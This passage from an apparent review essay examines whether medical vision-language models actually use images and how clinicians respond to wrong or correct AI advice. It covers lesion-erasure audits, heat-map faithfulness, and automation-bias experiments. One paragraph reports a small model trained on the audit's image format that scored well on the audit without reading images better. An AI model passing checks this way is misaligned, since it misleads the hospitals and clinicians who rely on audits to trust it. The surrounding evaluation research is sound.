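None of the eight systems is among the strongest now available. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports related tests on leading commercial models of the time. The tests used multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with an image. Removing the image lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Part of the accuracy that remains without the image is legitimate, because a good physician can often guess the diagnosis from the patient's history.

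Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. The options seem to have helped, because GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20% when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Some of the questions may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since many are online.

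Gu and colleagues also infer a good deal from the effect of shuffling the answer options. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer answers right out of 175 after shuffling, which they treat as a sign that it relies on superficial patterns. With the image, it got eight more right, which they attribute to chance or to the wrong options being less distracting when the model has the image. Neither change is large, but the first is more convincing because the other models also did worse after shuffling without the image.

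In their closest equivalent to the opposite-label swap, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the replacements. It was evidently using the images, since it chose the answer that matched the new one about half the time. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read.

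Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, audited nine commercial models that were current in late 2026. Swapping patients changes everything in the image, so they instead erased the lesion and left the rest alone. Software filled the area with plausible tissue. As a control, the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Their main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is

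share of erased images on which the model doesn't report the finding − share of control images on which it doesn't.

Here "doesn't report" means the model marks the finding as absent or refers the case to someone else. If it did so on 60% of erased images and 10% of control images, the gap would be 0.50. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or only detects editing. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47 on 219 lesions from colonoscopies, X-rays and other scans. The table shows one model from each company, plus MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on images edited this way.

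| Model | Correct when lesion present | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were almost equally accurate when a lesion was present, but their accuracy differed greatly when there was none. A hospital that tested them only on patients with lesions would think they were interchangeable.

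These models' answers depended on the image as well as the question. When Gurram and colleagues showed them a grey rectangle, none reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. GPT-5 had guessed without an image, but Gu and colleagues had told it to reply only with one of the options. Something in the images with erased lesions must have prompted the models to report findings, perhaps the surrounding tissue, an instrument or a part of the lesion that the software had missed. Some questions also asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and the image may still have contained another one. Even when the question named the finding, the models reported 38% to 54% of the erased lesions. On a subset of cases, telling three of the models to be cautious or giving them more time to reason didn't solve the problem.

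The erasures were the weakest part of the study. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of them without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 64.6% of the time on those 16, and 43.3% of the time on the other 20, with a margin of error from about 32% to 56%. Leftover traces of the lesions therefore seem to have inflated the headline figures without fully accounting for them. These results are interim, and only one specialist reviewed each type of image.

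MedScope-4B's excellent score is also less impressive than it looks. Gurram and colleagues tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp, and it did no better than the model it was built from. On edited images from new sources, it reported only 8.3% of erased lesions, but it was correct on 47.6% of images with a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Training a model on the format of an audit can help it pass the audit without making it better at reading images. A later version that was also trained on unedited images did much better on colonoscopy frames from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data.

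### Written reports and heat maps

Hospitals are likely to use these models to draft whole reports as well as to answer yes-or-no questions. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) extended the black-box test to chest X-ray reports written by eight models, and separated two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the report still mentions a disease after the visible evidence for it is hidden. In a contextual shortcut, the report stops mentioning a disease whose evidence is still visible, because something else is hidden. For example, a model might report fluid around the lungs only when it also detects an enlarged heart. The models whose reports scored best on the usual measures did not always rely most on the right part of the image, so a fluent and mostly accurate report is poor evidence that any particular sentence in it came from the X-ray.

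Many systems also give the clinician a heat map, but Durán and Jongsma pointed out that somebody has to show that the map is faithful to the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this for several small vision-language models in *Attention Without Grounding*. They divided each chest X-ray into a grid of up to 256 squares, greyed out one square at a time and recorded how much the model's answer changed. They then measured the correlation between these changes and the heat map. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

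For versions of MedGemma-4B the correlation was between −0.05 and −0.17, and for Qwen3-VL-8B it was −0.12. On a second set of X-rays the MedGemma figures were slightly above zero. With correlations this weak, the heat maps were almost useless for identifying which areas had affected the answer. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for a heat map to show.

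Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured how much of the heat fell inside outlines that radiologists had drawn around the disease. For every vision-language model, it was 22% or less. Maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers matched the real outlines better than shuffled ones. But one of these classifiers put only 20.9% of its heat inside the outlines, about the same as the best vision-language model, so the contrast between the two kinds of model is weaker than the paper suggests. The comparison with the greyed-out squares is better evidence against using these maps as a check, however convincing clinicians find them.

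Written explanations have a similar weakness. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to justify an answer it had given without an image, it produced a plausible rationale.

### Running an audit in a hospital

A hospital can test a commercial model by swapping images even if the vendor keeps its workings secret, because the test needs only labeled X-rays and the model's answers. The hospital should include patients with and without each finding, and calculate the SSP for each finding separately. A good result would justify measuring how often the model is right when a clinician disagrees with it, but wouldn't yet justify deferring to it. The test also can't show whether patients do better, since a model can correctly detect a disease in people whose treatment won't change.

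## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong predictions

The harm a wrong prediction does depends partly on whether the clinician notices the error. To study this, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers, attach advice from a real or pretend AI, and make sure some of the advice is wrong. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy on the cases with wrong advice to their accuracy under another condition.

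The choice of comparison condition matters a good deal. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists saw an AI's suggested rating while scoring mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The higher figures are for mammograms with a correct suggestion, not for unaided reading. They include any help the correct suggestions gave, so the 60-point gap among the least experienced radiologists overstates the harm done by the wrong ones.

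*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured the help and harm from AI predictions separately. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians to assess hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause alone or together. Each clinician judged three patients unaided, then six with help from a model that scored all three diagnoses. The errors were ones the model actually made. The researchers sorted its 135 predictions into 107 mostly right and 28 mostly wrong.

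Clinicians who saw every score made the right diagnosis 86% of the time on cases where the model was mostly right and 53% of the time on cases where it was mostly wrong. Unaided clinicians scored 80% and 63% on the same two groups, so the good predictions raised accuracy by 6 points and the bad ones lowered it by 10. The other 17 points of the 33-point gap arose because the model's mistakes fell on cases that clinicians also found hard. A comparison like the one in the mammogram experiment would count the whole gap as a loss. However, Dratsch and colleagues chose which cases got wrong predictions, so their cases need not have differed in difficulty like this.

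### Losses against an unaided baseline

Other studies that compared wrong advice with no advice also found losses of varying size. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Jabbour's group in which 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed patients with the same condition. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points.

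The loss was about twice as large in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study of general practitioners judging skin lesions. After the doctors saw wrong advice, their correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29. Their confidence rose by 5.7 points, so they could not have recognized the mistakes by feeling less sure.

Experience seems to protect some readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI marked a false aneurysm on the same scans. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The sample is small, and in the mammogram experiment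 even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where the AI gave wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. In one of those three, described by Bihorac, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, but the recommended diagnosis was ALS instead.

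The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the control group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the errors affected only the cases they were in, the loss on those was about 28 points. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so some of that gap may again come from sound advice helping the control group. Everyone also took the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

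### Evidence against the label

A physician who reads one written case never learns whether the advice was right, but in practice she sees what happens to her patients and might learn to distrust a bad system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between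 the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them at the end of the experiment. When the drug was effective, they withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity, which lowered each of those 13 patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

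Following the labels also made them harder to disprove. A physician who gave the effective drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients saw only about three of them go untreated, too few to show how such patients do without it. She saw about 13 untreated patients in the other group, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right. Likewise, if doctors always treat the patients a real model flags, they never find out how many would have recovered without treatment.

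Part of this deference was reasonable because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the system may have been sensible for that reason. Chance differences in recovery could have misled an individual physician, but they can't explain an average gap of 18.5 points between the two ratings among 105 physicians. Some initial trust in the labels could explain part of that gap. The researchers recruited participants through an online survey platform and relied on participants' statements that they were doctors.

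### Errors that clinicians caught

Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 physicians in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, which were unsafe for two of the six patients, and the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

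Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's abstract also counts cases where they asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have stopped the recommendation too. Physicians neither stopped nor escalated about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Only two physicians, both junior, gave in when the nurse argued for the AI's unsafe dose. But physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, a kind of error with its own literature.

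Festor and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, which they say may have inflated the rate at which physicians stopped them. An intensive-care doctor knows roughly what a normal dose is and can see when a recommendation is far outside it. The researchers also told the physicians that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively, and made them commit to a dose before seeing the AI's. Any of these could explain why these physicians resisted wrong recommendations better than those in the other experiments.

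Harm was also limited in pathology. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI help improved their performance overall. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%, and time pressure did not raise this rate.

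### Explanations

Many designers hope that explanations will let clinicians recognise bad predictions. This can work only if explanations of wrong predictions look different from those of right ones and clinicians examine them.

In the 2023 study of 457 clinicians, showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the 11.3-point loss. This is unsurprising, since heat maps did poorly in the audits of vision-language models. A clinician may also take a highlighted patch of lung as confirmation of the prediction.

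Festor and colleagues offered four kinds of explanation, including the data that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. Only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable recordings. Somebody who recognises an absurd dose may also not need to know where it came from, so the result is weak evidence about errors that are harder to spot.

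A written explanation can even add false evidence. In the myasthenia case, the AI supported its wrong diagnosis with an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that was not in the physicians' case file. A careful reader could have caught the error by checking the file, but not if the explanation had cited only real findings and weighed them badly.

### Automation bias or bad advice

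Zwaan and colleagues, who proposed the four zones for dividing work between clinicians and AI, dispute Qazi and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that wrong information from a human adviser also misleads physicians, so the trial may have measured the effect of bad advice in general. The objection is fair, because neither the trial nor the experiments with imaginary patients included a group that received the same errors under a colleague's name.

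Gaube and colleagues made that comparison in 2021. According to *Source-Dependent Deference*, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered accuracy under either label. Vinas and colleagues had also run their experiments earlier on members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based, and those participants trusted its labels in the same way.

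A randomised study from October 2026, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), fits this pattern. Physicians on internal medicine faculties rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they thought it came from. The similar adoption rates do not prove that physicians spot errors from the two sources equally well, but they give no sign that physicians are especially prone to follow AI. However, Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced final decisions more than human advice did.

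Zwaan and colleagues are probably right that much of the effect is ordinary advice-taking. Teaching staff about the weaknesses of language models may not help much if they would follow any confident adviser. The risk remains, and a model can spread it further than a colleague can, because a widely sold model repeats its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a consultant who misjudges one type of patient misleads the doctors who ask him.

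Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as bias is also a problem. In the first example of the disagreement table, a clinician who always defers accepts wrong advice in 60 of 1,000 cases but is still right more often than she would be alone. She shows automation bias only if she gives too little weight to evidence against the advice.

Researchers don't agree on how to count deference to wrong predictions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The pathology experiment counts only correct answers that participants changed to wrong ones after seeing the advice. The first method includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI, and there can be many of them.

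*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimates how often doctors make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in some consultations, and in others it ran in the background. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't. Counting every match would therefore have attributed to the AI many errors that doctors make anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

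### Withholding doubtful predictions

If wrong predictions mislead clinicians, one remedy is selective prediction, in which the software hides output that is likely to be unreliable. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that clinicians perform as they would without AI when the output is hidden. Dvijotham and colleagues made a similar assumption in their simulations of CoDoC. Jabbour and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to test this assumption.

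Of the 259 clinicians, 125 saw all of the model's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of 28 predictions, most of which were wrong. Before starting, these clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message was not an opinion about the patient.

The first version of the paper put accuracy on these 28 predictions at 66% unaided, 56% with the wrong predictions on display and 64% with them hidden. A revised version reports diagnosis and treatment separately:

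| On the 28 mostly wrong predictions | Unaided | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, but clinicians diagnosed disease less often than they did unaided, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more patients. Missed treatments rose significantly, from 31% to 42%, while the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. Unneeded treatments stayed at about the unaided level, so clinicians made worse treatment decisions for these patients after an abstention than they would have with no model at all.

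Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score for a disease as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the test question. The model also kept showing its scores for the patient's other possible diagnoses, which may have brought those diagnoses to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, compared with 2 points among those who had. Practice might therefore remove this effect, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance.

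Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall diagnostic accuracy of about 76% for unaided clinicians, 79% when they see every prediction and 81% when the bad ones are hidden. The corresponding figures for treatment are 73%, 75% and 77%. Hiding the bad predictions is the best policy on this crude measure, though a hospital that cares more about missed treatments than unneeded ones might still hesitate to do it.

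These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers used the known answers to choose which predictions to hide. In practice, software has to make that choice without the answers, using an estimate such as the model's confidence. If confidence is as high for wrong predictions as for correct ones, as it was for GPT-5-mini in the routing experiment by Xu and colleagues, software that relies on it will show many wrong predictions and hide many correct ones.

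### Warnings and first impressions

Software can also show a doubtful prediction with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

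This is promising, but planted errors make the task easier for the models that give the ratings, because those models have no particular tendency to make the same errors. When a language model makes an error by itself, the cause may be a gap in the medical literature or a misleading case description. Either could lead all four models to make the same error, and the traffic light would then be green.

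Another idea, suggested by Kempt and Nagel, is to make the clinician record her own answer before seeing the AI's. The evidence that this helps is weak so far. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In a trial with 70 physicians, average reasoning scores were 82% when the physician gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance.

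The order did affect how independent the two opinions were. When the AI was shown the physician's three diagnoses before answering, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who records an answer first therefore gets an independent second opinion only if the AI isn't shown that answer.

### Error rates in experiments and in practice

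Researchers choose how often the advice is wrong, and that choice can decide whether a tool appears to help or harm. Let b be the points of accuracy that clinicians gain from a right prediction, h the points they lose to a wrong one, and e the share of predictions that are wrong. Showing the predictions raises overall accuracy when (1 − e)b is greater than eh, which rearranges to

e < b / (b + h).

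For diagnosis in the 2025 experiment, b was 6 and h was 10, so the model would help as long as fewer than 37.5% of its predictions were wrong. About 21% were mostly wrong, and the formula gives a net gain of 2.7 points. If half had been wrong, as in the cases Qazi and colleagues altered, the same clinicians would have lost 2 points. In the pilot study with general practitioners, correct advice on everyday skin lesions raised accuracy by 13.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 24, so the advice would help as long as less than about 35% of it was wrong.

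Studies that leave a tool's errors unaltered tend to show better results for the tool. The Spanish family doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it, although at least one author was affiliated with the tool's maker. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* tested a real model for reading ear images and reported that 384 diagnoses changed from wrong to right when clinicians used it, while 46 changed from right to wrong.

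Values of b and h measured in an experiment may not hold in a hospital, because both may change with e. Clinicians who see an error in every third case may become suspicious, which would reduce the harm of each further error. If only one prediction in 100 is wrong, they may stop checking, and each error would then do more harm than any of these experiments measured. An experiment at that error rate would need thousands of cases to collect enough errors.

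The mix of patients in these experiments can also differ from practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to study how radiologists respond to AI when cancer is common, using mammograms half of which came from women with cancer. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that radiologists detect about five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary Swedish screening. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of the images has much more reason to believe an AI's warning than one who expects it in one of every 200.

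Planted errors also differ from a model's own errors, which can follow a pattern that clinicians could learn, as with chest drains. Errors scattered across written cases have no such pattern. Planted errors may be easier to recognise than a model's own, like the extreme doses, or harder, if a researcher has written a convincing argument for each.

The largest gap in this evidence is on predictions that clinicians cannot verify. In most of these experiments, the clinician had enough information to reach the right answer, and often did so unaided. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which automation bias grew as checking became more complex, so clinicians may resist wrong predictions even less when they cannot check them. But accepting a false ECG flag is not necessarily a mistake, since a cardiologist who can't tell true flags from false ones is right to order an ultrasound after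 either. Scoring each ultrasound ordered after a planted false flag as an error would therefore penalise her for the right decision.

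## Studies of clinicians who reject correct predictions

Clinicians who catch a model's errors may also reject its correct answers, as the intensive-care physicians did when they stopped 29% of the safe doses. To measure this under-reliance, researchers need the clinician's answers with and without the model's help, and a reference standard to determine which answers were correct.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* describes a study in which three professors and ten residents classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, they classified the same photographs again with the model's answers displayed.

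| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 300 | 500 | 500 | 1,300 |
| First answer differed from the model's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
| Accepted the model's answer | 50 | 157 | 188 | 395 |
| Right after accepting | 48 | 152 | 179 | 379 |
| Rejected the model's answer | 26 | 30 | 48 | 104 |
| Right after rejecting | 11 | 14 | 8 | 33 |
| Final accuracy, all readings | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |

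The clinicians accepted the model's answer in 79.2% of disagreements. They were right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

The model was right on 95 of the 100 photographs, so a clinician who accepted every answer would have scored 95%, more than any of the three groups. Over 1,300 readings, that would have produced 1,235 right answers, 64 more than the clinicians' 1,171. The published counts imply that in the 104 rejections the model was right 64 to 69 times, the clinician was right 33 times, and neither was right in the rest. Accepting the model's answer in those 104 cases would have gained 31 to 36 right answers, about half of the shortfall.

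Most of the other half comes from readings the paper doesn't count as rejections. In 33 cases, the clinician first gave the right answer, which matched the model's, then three months later gave a wrong one with the model's right answer on the screen. The paper attributes this to ordinary variation between readings. That is plausible, but these clinicians still went against correct advice.

The clinicians had some sense of when to doubt the model. It was wrong in 4% of the cases where they accepted its answer and in over a third of those where they rejected it. But rejecting an answer improves accuracy only if the clinician is more likely than the model to be right, and even the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the model's answer.

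The study is weak evidence that ear doctors should accept every prediction. All the model's errors were on the same five photographs, so the evidence about justified rejections comes from thirteen people reading five pictures. Another set of 100 photographs could easily have contained one such error, or ten. The researchers also counted an answer as right if it agreed with two ear specialists, and they left out every photograph on which those two disagreed. The test set had no normal ears. The result therefore supports accepting the model's answer only on fairly clear images of abnormal ears from the hospital that trained it.

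### Early cancer in the gullet

In Barrett's oesophagus, acid reflux has changed the lining of the gullet into tissue that can become cancerous. An endoscopist who sees a suspicious patch can't confirm early cancer by eye and has to wait for a pathologist to examine a biopsy. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without a model that marked suspicious areas. The study used pathology reports as the reference standard.

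| Endoscopist's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, right with it | 629 | 50 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Wrong without AI, wrong with it | 154 | 79 |

The endoscopists were right in 710 of these 1,034 decisions (68.7%) without the model and in 770 (74.5%) with it. The model was right in 880 (85.1%). Roser and colleagues describe 16% of the decisions as disregarding correct advice. These are the 165 decisions counted as 11 and 154 in the "model right" column. In 154 of them, the endoscopist was wrong both without the model and with it.

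In 310 cases, either only the model or only the endoscopist was right initially. The model was right in 240 of these, and endoscopists switched to its answer in 86. Endoscopists were right in the other 70, but switched to the model's wrong answer in 20. They therefore ended with the correct answer in 136 of the 310 cases, or 44%. Choosing at random between the two answers would have been right about 50% of the time, and always following the model would have been right 77% of the time.

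In a survey afterwards, participants rated the model as fairly trustworthy, so general distrust doesn't seem to explain why they disregarded it. When Roser and colleagues asked them for their reasons, participants often couldn't give a specific one and said that the model's answer "did not feel right". The display may have contributed, because the model's mark sometimes flickered. The mark was steady for 82.2% of the changes from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. A steady mark may therefore be a sign that the model is right, and the software could display that information to the endoscopist.

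More than half of the videos showed cancer or its precursors, far more than an endoscopist would see in routine check-ups. Endoscopists who rarely find cancer have good reason to discount a positive result, but that habit would have hurt their performance here. On the other hand, missing a cancer does much more harm than the biopsy that usually follows a false alarm, so the treatment threshold is low enough to justify acting on many marks that look doubtful.

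### Disagreements that nobody settled

Counts of disagreements are much less useful without a reference standard. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) compared cardiologists with software that reads stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart at rest and then working hard). Among 854 patients, the two disagreed about coronary artery disease in 113. The cardiologist alone suspected disease in 77 and the software alone in 36. The study did not determine who was right, so it can't establish whether the cardiologists should have deferred.

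If a hospital already investigates everyone whose scan worries the cardiologist, investigating the software's extra positives as well would add 36 patients, or 4%. The software and the cardiologists disagreed more often about patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease. The software analyses only images, while cardiologists also know the patient's history. That is a reason to give the cardiologists' judgement more weight in these cases, but it doesn't prove they were right. The software did not assess 222 of the scans because their image quality was poor.

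Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 cardiologists how sure of their own diagnosis they would need to be to take no further action when AI contradicted it. For cases where the AI reported disease they had not found, their average answer was 65%. Taken literally, that leaves a 35% chance of disease, which is higher than the 30.5% chance that justified an ultrasound after Carter and colleagues' ECG software flagged a patient. The cardiologists were more cautious in their other answers, where most said they would order more tests, ask a colleague or go back over the patient's records.

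### How radiologists weigh a probability

The studies so far show that clinicians reject good advice, but not how they combine it with what they already believe. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists do this. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimate the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

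Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once, but 33 in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. In these two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. The reference standard was the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, who also saw the clinical history.

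The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates an average of 18.3% closer to them, but did not make the radiologists more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4.0%. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates could improve on the AI's, but the radiologists weren't combining the two well.

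Although the average was flat, the AI's probabilities helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent or when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist had been confident that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

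log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and her own, and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight close to 1 but gave the AI's too little. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

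In an invented example of how these errors interact, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30% (odds of 0.43). The AI's score is three times as likely with disease as without it, but mostly because of the same shadow. Given what she has already seen, the score should multiply her odds by only 1.2, which raises her estimate to 34%. If she treats the score as independent evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 and reaches 43%, which is too high even though she underweighted the score. Telling her to trust the AI more would increase the error, since full weight would take her to 56%.

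In this model, the AI's help is harmful in some cases because of the double counting. If radiologists only underweighted the AI, they would change their minds too seldom but always in the right direction, so seeing its output could never harm their decisions. Paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people underweight AI predictions, and its estimates suggest that they give more weight to an AI they believe is more accurate.

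Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's score to calculate whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output should read each case. They weighed diagnostic errors against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and it was rarely the two together. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

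Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest gain when a router could show radiologists the AI's answer, though they pooled several doctors into one composite reader. The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also uses a 2019 design, and a stronger one would probably handle more of the cases alone, but the finding about how people combine evidence is less likely to be out of date.

### What an override rate can show

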